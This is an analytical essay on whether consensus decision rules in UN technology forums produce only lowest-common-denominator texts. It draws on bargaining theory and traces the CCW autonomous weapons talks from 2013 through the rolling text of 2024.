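# What consensus-rule UN technology forums have actually produced

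## What does consensus mean in UN technology talks?

Several United Nations bodies that deal with technology adopt a text only if no participating state objects to it. Governments have used this method, called consensus, in talks on autonomous weapons, state conduct in cyberspace, the running of the internet and, lately, artificial intelligence. Critics say that because the most reluctant government can stop anything, only weak texts survive. Human Rights Watch, in *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), blamed the rule for letting a few countries prevent progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at a conference that year. In a 2007 note for the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, the secretariat mentioned the common view that consensus yields the "lowest common denominator" of the participants' positions, and added that the method may also raise the chance of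 adopting anything at all.

Governments that want common rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need to know which of those two effects dominates because they have to choose where to negotiate. If a consensus forum can only produce what the least willing state already accepts, years spent there are mostly wasted. But governments that leave would give up talks that include the United States, China and Russia, which matters if the forum sometimes does better.

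Consensus means that a text is adopted without a vote because no participating state formally objects. Not every state has to support the text. According to UNCITRAL, the UN's Office of Legal Affairs has repeatedly said that no authoritative definition exists, but the office's working definition is equivalent to this one. Under a "written silence procedure", nobody has to speak, and a proposal passes unless someone objects in writing. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) chose the chair of their annual meeting this way in autumn 2025, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025).

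Consensus differs from unanimity, which means that nobody votes against a proposal. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) gives an example of unanimity without consensus. In 2018 a UN conference on small arms adopted its outcome by 98 votes to none, but this was not consensus in the strict sense because two states had objected to paragraphs on ammunition and the conference had voted on those. Overwhelming support does not count as consensus either. When Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, delegations argued over whether near-total agreement was enough, and the conference president ruled that it was not.

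The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, can always put a resolution to a vote. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure, sets out the threshold for passing one: a simple majority of the yes and no votes, or two thirds of them on "important questions" such as peace and security. The Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions without a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Arms control is the main exception. At the Assembly's eightieth session, its disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted, by Ebo and Prizeman's count. Assembly resolutions are recommendations whether or not they are put to a vote.

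People often compare consensus to the Security Council veto, as Mexico did in the disarmament committee in 2024. Both allow a single state to block a decision. But only five states hold the Council veto, they use it by casting a negative vote, and the resolutions they stop could have bound every UN member. In a consensus forum, every participant can block, whatever its size, usually to stop a recommendation or a draft.

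### Where the rule sits

Some UN bodies can decide only by consensus, while others merely prefer it. UN lawyers hold that any single member of a UN organ can require a vote, except in the rare bodies formally limited to consensus. In an ordinary committee, the majority can therefore outvote a lone objector if it is willing to break with custom. Where consensus is the only option, one objector can block a decision, and UNCITRAL notes the worry that a participant can then "hold the others to ransom".

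The Review Conferences of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties, meet periodically and can adopt new protocols. They decide by consensus, but their rule on decisions does not use the word. Rule 34 in the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers only to Article 8 of the convention, which mentions the majority needed to convene a conference. The practice of consensus rests on a statement by the president of the 2001 conference, recorded in the CCW's *Final Document* (2001). When that conference adopted its rules, the president said that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote".

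The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which is open to all parties, has less room to depart from consensus. Its mandate, the decision that sets what a UN body will discuss or negotiate and until when, requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The General Assembly put a similar clause into the mandate of the cyber Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to every UN member and ran from 2021 to 2025. The older cyber expert groups had a limited membership and no formal rules of procedure. Ebo and Prizeman explain that these groups worked by consensus out of custom, but the custom was strong enough that a single expert's objection has sometimes blocked a report.

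Habit also explains why governments used consensus to adopt the texts of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in 2003 and 2005, and its later reviews, when they could have voted. The General Assembly's recent resolutions on AI fall under its ordinary rules, so governments can always vote on them.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN discussion meeting that grew out of WSIS, does not fit this scheme because its participants negotiate no outcome that anyone could block. Companies, civil society groups and engineers attend alongside governments. The consensus rule affects the IGF indirectly, when governments negotiate in the General Assembly over whether it should continue and on what terms.

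UN bodies commonly settle procedural questions by vote, but CCW parties decide these by consensus too, so they need consensus even to begin a meeting formally. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers' participation, and the parties met in "informal mode" instead (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* includes campaigners' complaints about a similar dispute a year earlier.

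### One sentence through a negotiation

Suppose the chair of a cyber group includes this sentence in a first draft: "States shall not use automated tools to attack one another's power grids." The sentence is invented, but what happens to it is typical.

The chair's draft is a rolling text, which the chair revises from session to session as agreement shifts. The autonomous weapons group had versions dated December 2025 and June 2026, followed by draft reports on 7 July and 3 September, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). At each reading, the chair asks whether anyone objects. WFUNA's *Understanding Consensus* (2026), a teaching guide, describes how negotiation on a change continues if one delegate objects to it.

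Suppose a draft says, "States shall not use automated tools to attack one another's power grids." State A objects to "shall" because it sounds like a treaty. State B refuses "should" because it thinks the law already forbids such attacks and a softer verb would suggest otherwise. State C wants the rule to apply only in peacetime. The draft now reads, "States [shall] [should] not use automated tools to attack one another's power grids [in peacetime]." The square brackets mark words that remain in dispute, and they can stay in the text after the meeting ends. In 1972, for example, UNCITRAL bracketed the provisions it could not settle in a draft convention and left them for a later diplomatic conference.

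Delegates do disagree over single verbs. On 3 September 2026 the chair of the autonomous weapons group told delegates that some could not accept "shall" in one paragraph and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He deleted the paragraph, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

More often a chair looks for substitute wording. The chair can borrow "agreed language", phrases that everyone has accepted before. The same chair redrafted another paragraph to match the preamble of the CCW, which every party had already joined. A chair can also add qualifiers until no state has to give anything up. For the power grids the chair might offer: "States are encouraged to refrain from using automated tools against power grids in ways contrary to their obligations under international law." A, B and C can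 all accept that sentence, but it asks them to refrain only from what the law already forbids.

Their acceptance is provisional, though, because diplomats work on the principle, which they repeat constantly, that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. B may have given up "shall" in return for a paragraph on technical assistance elsewhere in the draft. If that paragraph is cut, B can ask for "shall" to be restored. This makes concessions safer to offer, but it also means that a late objection to one line threatens the whole document. In Geneva, the chair handled four linked paragraphs as one package and moved them to an informal evening session. Switzerland warned that diluting the text any further could jeopardize everything.

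A mandate ends on a fixed date, and a delegation still blocking agreement late on the last evening knows the others will blame it. Pressure on holdouts grows as more delegations settle for what is on offer, according to the United Nations' guide. On the last day of the 2026 talks, the United Nations transcript shows, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which means acting as if the deadline has not passed, and asked everyone to return at 7:30 that evening. The group adopted its report by consensus that Friday, 4 September, the chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Adoption takes a few seconds, in which the chair asks for objections, hears none and brings down the gavel.

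States make their statements after the gavel, or sometimes before it. State C says that it joined consensus in a spirit of flexibility and does not consider itself bound by the line on power grids. Real states with opposing politics have made similar statements without blocking adoption. After the cyber working group adopted its final report in July 2025, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Two years earlier, eleven states, including China and Russia, reserved the right to "interpret or reject" provisions of the same group's progress report.

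Ebo and Prizeman worry that this encourages an à la carte approach, in which states pick the parts of an agreement they like. Negotiators are also less likely to treat a passage as agreed language later once a state has distanced itself from it. States can even bargain over how the adoption is recorded. After Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from a UN framework on ammunition, the procedural report stated that the working group had adopted its final report "without a vote" rather than "by consensus". UN lawyers regard "without a vote" as weaker because it may imply that delegations do not feel closely associated with what they let pass.

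On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister declared that 128 states had reached consensus on autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This consensus meant that none of the 128 had blocked the group's report, which is significant. But just before joining it, Türkiye had put on record that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

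### A ladder for judging outputs

The scale below ranks texts roughly by how much they burden a reluctant state, from least to most. This allows more precise comparisons than calling a text "weak" or "strong".

1. Meeting: states talk and adopt nothing of substance.
2. Chair's summary: the chair writes down what happened, under the chair's own name, and no state has to accept it.
3. Agreed description: states let through a text that says what something is, or what law already applies to it, and asks for no new conduct.
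4. Voluntary norm: states agree on a standard of conduct that creates no new legal duty.
5. Standing institution: states create a body that goes on meeting after the talks that produced it have ended.
6. Negotiating mandate: states instruct a body to draft an instrument, usually by a set date.
7. Binding instrument: a treaty or protocol creates legal duties for the states that join it.

The middle of the order is debatable. A standing institution with nothing to do may be worth less than one good norm, and a mandate is only a promise to try. A protocol, at the top, can also commit a reluctant government to less than it seems, since the government can allow its adoption and then never join. The method of adoption does not affect a text's rank, because UN lawyers hold that consensus makes a decision neither more nor less binding than a vote does.

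The ladder ranks outputs, meaning texts, institutions and mandates. Effects are changes in what states do, and they need separate evidence. An army may ignore a binding protocol that its government has ratified, and a voluntary norm may change how a ministry plans its operations. A state may also comply with a rule because it never intended to do what the rule forbids, in which case the output has had no effect.

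| Forum | Dates | Who takes part | Decision rule | Highest rung reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW conferences | Convention 1980; Review Conferences since 1995 | 128 parties | Consensus, by recorded practice | Binding instrument |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Informal from 2014; GGE since 2017 | All CCW parties | Consensus, by mandate | Negotiating mandate, legal form left open |
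| Cyber GGEs | 2004–2021 | 15 to 25 states | Consensus, by custom | Voluntary norm |
| Cyber OEWGs | 2019–2025 | All UN members | Consensus, by mandate | Standing institution |
| WSIS and its reviews | Summits 2003 and 2005; reviews 2015 and 2025 | All UN members, with others consulted | Consensus, by habit | Standing institution |
| IGF | Yearly since 2006 | Governments, companies, civil society, technical experts | None needed: no negotiated outcome | Chair's summary |
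| General Assembly work on AI | Since 2024 | All UN members | Vote available, consensus sought | Standing institution |

The entry for autonomous weapons is the most open to argument. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two years to elaborate an international instrument. It postponed deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree a clear mandate for binding rules. The group's mandate to draft an instrument puts it on the sixth rung, but a mandate to draft a treaty would have placed it much higher on that rung.

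## Why would a consensus rule weaken a text, and when would it not?

In a 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal made the complaint about lowest common denominators more precise. His claim, known as the "law of the least ambitious program", applies when states can manage a problem jointly only if all the significant parties agree, and when they consider the proposed measure "only on its own merits". In that case, Underdal wrote, collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

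Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out three assumptions behind Underdal's law: decisions need unanimity or consensus, governments are roughly rational in that they choose positions by comparing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal offered these as useful simplifications. He granted that arguments, compensation or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party, but he thought the international system still favours whoever opposes new action.

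In 1998, Underdal narrowed the law by arguing that only "pivotal" parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, entered into force even though the United States repudiated it. A UN consensus forum also gives a veto to states that are not pivotal, such as one with no autonomous weapons and no plans to build any. So a formal consensus rule could produce weaker texts than Underdal's revised law implies.

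### Five states and one rule

Suppose five states are negotiating a restriction on some technology. The status quo is a strictness of 0, meaning no restriction. The states' ideal levels of strictness are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and these numbers also serve as their names. Between any two outcomes, each state prefers the one closer to its ideal.

With no rule (0), State 1 is one unit below what it wants. A rule of 2 is one unit above, so 2 is the highest it will accept. The other four states all prefer 2 to no rule, so consensus can produce a rule of 2 but nothing higher. The result may also be lower. If State 1 writes the draft, it can propose a rule of 1, and the others will accept it because the alternative is no rule.

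Majority voting with free amendment settles at 6, the median, because States 6, 8 and 9 prefer it to anything lower and States 1, 4 and 6 prefer it to anything higher. If State 9 could instead put a rule of 9 to a single yes-or-no vote, with no amendments, States 6 and 8 would support it over having no rule, and it would pass by three votes to two.

| State | Strictest rule it accepts over none | Gain from 0 to 2 | Gain from 0 to 6 | Gain from 2 to 6 |
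|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| State 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| State 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| State 8 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| State 9 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If strictness moves from 0 to 6, State 1 loses four units and the others gain 20 in total. If the others could give State 1 something else worth a little over four units, all five would be better off than with no rule, and consensus would produce the same strictness as the vote.

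A more realistic comparison starts from 2, because consensus can get that far without compensating anyone. State 1 still loses four units in a move from 2 to 6, but the others now gain only 12 in total, and State 4 gains nothing. States 6, 8 and 9 would therefore have to compensate State 1. Their gains could cover its loss if a unit is worth about the same to each government. But if State 1 believes that its survival depends on the technology, its real loss might be 40, which is more than the other states' gains could cover.

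### Paying for consent

Compensation can be a side payment, such as money or technical help, or a package deal, which combines several issues so that a state losing on one gains on another. Either way, states no longer judge the measure only on its own merits, so Underdal's law does not apply.

In the 1980s, European governments negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants under unanimity, and Britain was the least ambitious of them. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the others compensated governments that had sided with Britain until Britain was isolated and chose to make concessions. The same approach did not settle a dispute over catalytic converters for small cars. The reluctant governments were numerous enough to hold out, and an ambitious agreement became possible only after majority voting replaced unanimity.

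In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why deals of this kind are hard to make. They asked how many members of a group a rational person would want to agree before the group could act. "External costs", the harms that other people's decisions impose on this person, fall as the required number rises. They reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can block a harmful decision. The costs of reaching a decision rise with the required number, and climb steeply as it approaches unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

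For most business, a group can use a rule that requires less than unanimity. But someone who could be severely harmed by a decision may refuse any rule that doesn't give them something close to a veto. Governments may well see decisions about their weapons this way, which would help explain why they keep consensus in arms control.

Agreement becomes harder to reach as a rule approaches unanimity because participants bargain harder. When everyone must agree, each participant has "a monopoly of an essential resource", its consent, and can try to get the whole benefit of the agreement in exchange for it. Under a looser rule, the others can go to someone else. Buchanan and Tullock give an example from town planning in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. Some municipalities let any 20% of the neighbouring owners block a change in how a property may be used, so the applicant needs the consent of the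 other 80%, which is much easier to get than everyone's. An owner who holds out for more money gets nothing if too few others help block the change.

State 1 in the example runs no such risk. It would accept slightly more than four units, but it knows that the others stand to gain 12, so it has reason to ask for 11 and to exaggerate how much it dislikes the rule, which the others cannot verify. State 4, seeing that reluctance is rewarded, may invent objections of its own. States 6, 8 and 9 each hope that the other two will provide the compensation.

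Buchanan and Tullock thought that rational parties would eventually reach an efficient bargain, though the bargaining might take more time and effort than the gains justified. They expected this effort to rise with the size of the group, so a forum with 128 parties and a two-year mandate may run out of time before it reaches a bargain. They also expected unanimity to work poorly where members differ sharply, because such members bargain too hard but are too afraid of being outvoted to give up the veto.

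Two more obstacles are common in arms control. A forum whose mandate covers a single kind of weapon has few issues to trade in a package deal. And a state that accepts a benefit now in return for restraint later may break its promise, especially if nobody can inspect what it does.

Package deals can also strengthen the countries that block agreement. In the Doha Round of trade talks, which began in 2001, developing countries agreed to take common positions on many issues at once, according to Steinberg (2009), *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*. In the previous round, they had taken positions issue by issue, so richer countries could split them by offering one of them a better deal. Bundling the issues made that harder, and the developing countries repeatedly blocked proposals from the United States and Europe.

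### What failure leaves in place

Underdal assumed that if talks fail, each state decides for itself. Hovi and Sprinz point out that an earlier agreement often remains in force instead. Under consensus, any state can then block changes to that agreement, whether it is strict or lax. At a European treaty conference in 1996 and 1997, Britain led an attempt to limit the effects of certain rulings by the European Court of Justice. This was the least ambitious programme on offer, and it failed because it needed unanimity. In the five-state example, if a rule of 6 were already in force, State 1 could not weaken it without the consent of States 6, 8 and 9.

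A consensus rule can cause problems when circumstances change. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf warned in 1988 of a "joint decision trap", in which an outdated policy stays in place as long as a single member prefers it. A new technology usually has few international rules, so the government defending the status quo is likely to be the least ambitious one as well.

Negotiators can sometimes change what happens when there is no agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, because adopting the ruling took consensus. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), reversed this in 1995, and a ruling now takes effect unless there is a consensus to reject it, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A UN body's end date works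 in a similar way. Supporters need consensus to renew a mandate that expires, while opponents need consensus to close a body that has no end date.

The order of proposals can matter too. Suppose a keen state wants a strict rule and a reluctant state wants a lenient one, but both would accept either over no rule. If the strict rule comes up first, the reluctant state can reject it, knowing that the keen state will then accept the lenient one. If the lenient rule comes up first, the keen state can reject it and wait for the strict one. Hovi and Sprinz use this case to show that unanimity does not always favour the less ambitious option. Since the last option wins, a chair who chooses which draft to present on the final evening has some influence over the result. That influence is limited to options that every state prefers to failure, so in the five-state example it could raise the result from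 1 to 2, but no further.

### Power and the threat to leave

Consensus gives every state the same formal right to object, but some states can use it more easily than others. The clearest example again comes from trade. In 1991 the United States and the European Community wanted every GATT member to accept a set of agreements that most developing countries had refused. According to Steinberg, the two would withdraw from the GATT, sign a nearly identical new one, and offer its trading terms only to countries that accepted all the agreements. Their negotiators called this plan "the power play". A country that refused risked losing guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. The plan allowed the United States and the European Community to set the terms of the WTO.

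In the five-state example, the power play is for the other four states to leave, make a rule of 6 among themselves, and penalize State 1 for staying out. If the penalty exceeds four units, State 1 will join. A four-unit threat has the same effect on State 1's decision as a four-unit payment, but it leaves State 1 worse off than before the talks.

Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, found that states usually launched trade rounds through bargaining based on rules and closed them through bargaining based on market power. Steinberg called the consensus rule "organized hypocrisy" because it respects the equality of states only on paper. Powerful states keep the rule partly because the talks give them information they can use in setting the agenda. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) also says that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto, and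 proposes supporting the search for consensus with "a visible shadow of a vote".

So consensus can produce much more than the least willing state wanted, if that state is weak. Threats of this kind are less effective against a major power, and they can also stop working over time. By 2009 the United States and the European Community had signed so many separate trade agreements, each with its own guarantee of access, that Steinberg thought they could not repeat the manoeuvre.

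A threat to make a disarmament treaty elsewhere is usually milder than a threat to close a market. State 1 would lose its say over the wording and perhaps some reputation. It might benefit from staying out, because its rivals would accept limits that it did not.

Reluctant states can also threaten to leave. While Britain was renegotiating its terms of entry to the European Community in the mid-1970s, Prime Minister Harold Wilson declined to commit to staying. As Schneider and Cederman (1994) recount in *The change of tide in political cooperation*, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, took this as a possible threat to leave and made concessions. Schmidt later described the deal as "by no means cheap for Germany".

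The best argument for consensus is that State 1 can usually ignore an Assembly resolution or decline to join a treaty, so the majority's rule of 6 is better than a consensus rule of 2 only if State 1 obeys it. If State 1 carries out most of the activity in question, a weak rule that it follows may achieve more than a strong one that it ignores. Any opt-in treaty involves this trade-off between depth and coverage.

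Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, recommended avoiding Underdal's law by negotiating among fewer countries, chosen for their importance. This prevents less important countries from vetoing an agreement, but it does not help if the most reluctant country is also one of the most important, as it may well be in talks on military technology.

### Agreeing on words

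States can also adopt a text by consensus while disagreeing about what it means. Suppose the chair proposes that all five states should apply "appropriate restrictions". State 1 takes this to mean a strictness of 1, State 9 takes it to mean 9, and both can tell their parliaments that they got what they wanted. Diplomats often call this constructive ambiguity. It lets them finish on time and keep the subject on the agenda for later talks.

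Whether the text achieves more than the minimum depends on who interprets it afterwards. A court can take a rule further than some of its signatories would like. The European Court of Justice did this, and the British proposals of 1996 and 1997 were a reaction to it. Steinberg describes something similar at the WTO, where the appeals body made trade rules more liberal while member states were too divided to stop it. In such cases, consensus helps the states that want stricter rules, because the reluctant states would need everyone's agreement to overturn the interpretation.

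The UN technology forums have no courts of their own, so each state can keep its own reading of the text. State 1 has committed itself only to what it already wanted.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined. According to Downs and colleagues, this caused problems over Japan's promise not to fortify its Pacific island territories. But they doubt that vagueness explains most of the violations. The United States built two aircraft carriers of close to 36,000 tons, even though the treaty set a clear limit of 33,000 tons for carriers converted from battle cruisers.

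### How much of the weakness comes from the rule?

A shallow text adopted by consensus might have been shallow under any rule. Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suspected that states were choosing easy treaties, which would explain why states generally comply even when nobody enforces them. Other scholars had concluded from this compliance that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare the states to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to simpler music.

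In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The threat that the other will stop cooperating for a while deters each from cheating. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, threatening to stop for only two periods is enough. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and beyond a cut of about 37% even a permanent end to cooperation would not deter cheating. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general point is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

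The historical record partly fits this argument. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required cuts in launchers and bombers but let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this but note that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time.

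In consensus forums, people may therefore blame the decision rule for weak texts when the cause is weak enforcement. If State 9 expects others to cheat on a rule of 6, it may not want that rule either, and switching to majority voting would not fix that.

The closest statistical comparisons of decision rules don't measure treaty depth. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared two projects that turned case studies and expert judgments into data. The larger project divided 23 environmental regimes into 92 parts and collected 172 expert ratings, with two experts rating most parts separately. Regimes often met their goals even when they required consensus or unanimity. Where a problem had improved considerably under a consensus rule, the experts judged the regime's causal influence very strong in 26.2% of cases and significant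 in another 44.3%.

These figures are evidence against the idea that consensus makes a regime useless. They do not show that consensus regimes are deep, since a regime may meet its goals only because they are easy. However, the project tested the argument of Downs and colleagues about shallow treaties and concluded that this argument could not explain the patterns of compliance.

Sommerer and colleagues (2021) found that majority voting has an independent positive effect on how quickly international organisations increase their output of decisions, though more decisions need not mean deeper ones. Selection is also a problem, because states decide where to keep the veto. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, treat the move to collective decision-making as a choice between protecting the national veto and surrendering it. Organisations that vote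 may be the ones whose members had less to fear from losing a vote.

### Conditions to test

A text beats the minimum if it commits the least willing state to something that this state would have refused on its own merits. The difficulty is that states exaggerate their reluctance in order to bargain. A retreat from an opening position is therefore weak evidence of a real concession. A refusal that a government kept up for years, or repeated in other forums, is a better guide to what it would actually have rejected. On the arguments above, consensus should produce more than the minimum when at least one of these conditions holds, and more reliably when several do:

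1. Failure would cost the least willing state something it values, such as a forum that it uses or a rule that it relies on. A mandate that is about to expire matters only if this state wants to keep it.
2. The same deal gives that state something else it wants. The record should show it dropping an objection at about the time another passage, or a promise outside the text, goes its way.
3. The other states can go ahead without it, by voting or by making a separate treaty, and being left out would hurt it. If it can stay out at no cost, the threat should make no difference.
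4. It is objecting alone, or its allies settle first. A group of states that holds out together should be able to keep the text at the minimum, above all if the group includes a major power.
5. The text is vague, but a court, an expert body or a review process has the authority to say later what it requires, and the least willing state cannot block the interpretation by itself.

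## What did the autonomous weapons talks produce between 2013 and 2025?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, warned about such weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?* Later that year the CCW parties told the chair of their annual meeting to convene informal talks "to discuss the questions" that these technologies raised, with no mandate to reach an agreement. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a chronology of the process, lists three such meetings, from 2014 to 2016.

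The 2016 Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with the expert group, which first met in November 2017. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the parties left this mandate broad on purpose because, after three years of talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was.

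Most of what the group later agreed on concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles come up constantly. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. These principles apply to every weapon, so a sentence requiring autonomous weapons to comply with IHL adds no new legal obligations, although it does rule out the argument that a new technology falls outside the law.

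### Eleven principles

In 2018 the group drew up ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW's annual meeting adopted the list that November.

Several of the principles restate law: IHL applies fully to these weapons, humans remain accountable for using them, and states must check whether a new weapon would be illegal. Under two others, which are closer to voluntary norms, states should consider safeguards against hacking and terrorist acquisition and make risk assessments part of weapon design. Some others concern the talks themselves, including one that describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. States could later cite that principle against moving the subject elsewhere.

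In 2019 the group added one principle, (c), under which "human–machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The amount of interaction required depends on the context and the weapon. Most states had wanted the term "human control". The United States preferred "human judgment", the term in its own military directive, and Australia also criticized "control" as open to contradictory readings. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the United States, although earlier reports had used it. Each report needs new consent, so a state can block wording that it accepted in an earlier one.

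Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, pointed out that France and Germany promoted the list of principles outside the CCW as a "political declaration". The CCW expert group's own report listed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

Russia objected that year to giving the group the task of developing the rules as well as clarifying them, but the annual meeting put the word "development" into the mandate anyway. Almost every state wanted 30 days of meetings over the next two years, while Russia alone insisted on 20. They settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021.

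### The failure of 2021

The group's 2020 round ended without a substantive report, leaving much for the December 2021 Review Conference. The Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed both a political declaration recording the group's achievements and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". One draft would have let the group "negotiate an instrument", according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021).

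Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes how this plan failed. India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration premature because it went beyond language everyone had already accepted. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration repeating the 2019 principles would ignore the progress made since. Some delegations feared that "instrument" meant a treaty. Russia rejected the whole plan and wanted to renew the old mandate. The group agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that "no consensus was reached", and the rest became a chair's summary.

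The Review Conference adopted a compromise mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group got 10 days for 2022, though most delegations wanted 15 or 20. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

Accounts differ over who was to blame. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. Stop Killer Robots also named the United States, Britain and India, while The Japan Times (2021) put Japan and the United States first. These accounts are compatible, because under consensus one firm refusal is enough to block agreement. The outcome therefore doesn't show how many of the others would have held out without Russia.

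### What survived in 2023

The group's short 2022 report restated existing law on the responsibility of states and of the people who plan attacks. The 2023 report contained more, though the group had removed some material from the chair's draft.

Flávio Damico of Brazil drafted the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). His draft covered weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. It also included measures to make such systems sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. Neither passage remained in the final version. Most delegations had supported the predictability requirement, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2023).

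The main conclusion the group adopted was that states must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". The ICRC judged that this "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", since it gives no guidance on which weapons those are. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) called the conclusion circular.

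The group also agreed that states should, "where necessary", limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operations. These limits were new in an agreed text, but the ICRC noted that armed forces generally applied them already. So even the most concrete part of the report called for little change from a reluctant military.

Article 36 suspected that Russia, the United States, China and India accepted this much because a complete failure would have encouraged other states to start treaty talks elsewhere. If so, the possibility of talks elsewhere improved the consensus text. But Article 36 was guessing at the four states' motives, and it wanted states to leave the forum.

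### The mandate of November 2023

At the annual meeting six months later, Russia rejected several of the chair's procedural proposals during a full day of debate, and the parties never confirmed their rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will reported that delegates discussed the expert group's new mandate only behind closed doors, partly after hours.

The talks still produced their strongest mandate so far. Under the CCW's final report, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegations had fought over the word "instrument" in 2021, but "without prejudging its nature" made it acceptable because one government could read it as a treaty and another as a code of conduct. The group was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and had to report to the Review Conference in 2026.

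The mandate covered elements of an instrument, but the group still had no authority to negotiate the instrument itself, which left the mandate just short of the sixth rung of the ladder. Even so, Russia, which had wanted a simple renewal in 2021, accepted a text in 2023 that pointed towards an instrument. The mandates advanced further in these years than the substantive conclusions did, perhaps because a mandate does not commit anyone to the result.

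### How the rolling text worked

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group from 2024. He gave delegations a draft of all the elements early on, instead of leaving the drafting to the last days of the mandate. In a briefing to UN members (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), he called this rolling text his "best guess" at what the elements could look like and planned to update it twice a year. "Friends of the Chair", delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland, collected views from other delegations and their capitals.

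The draft had its first full reading in August 2024. It defined LAWS as weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and extended this to weapons needing only "nominal human input" after activation. Supporters of that phrase wanted to prevent designers from escaping the rules by adding a token button for someone to press. Others found the phrase too vague. The chair removed it before the week ended (in den Bosch, 2024, *Chair's summary*). Several delegations then complained that they were seeing the new wording for the first time, and some asked to return to the version from three days earlier.

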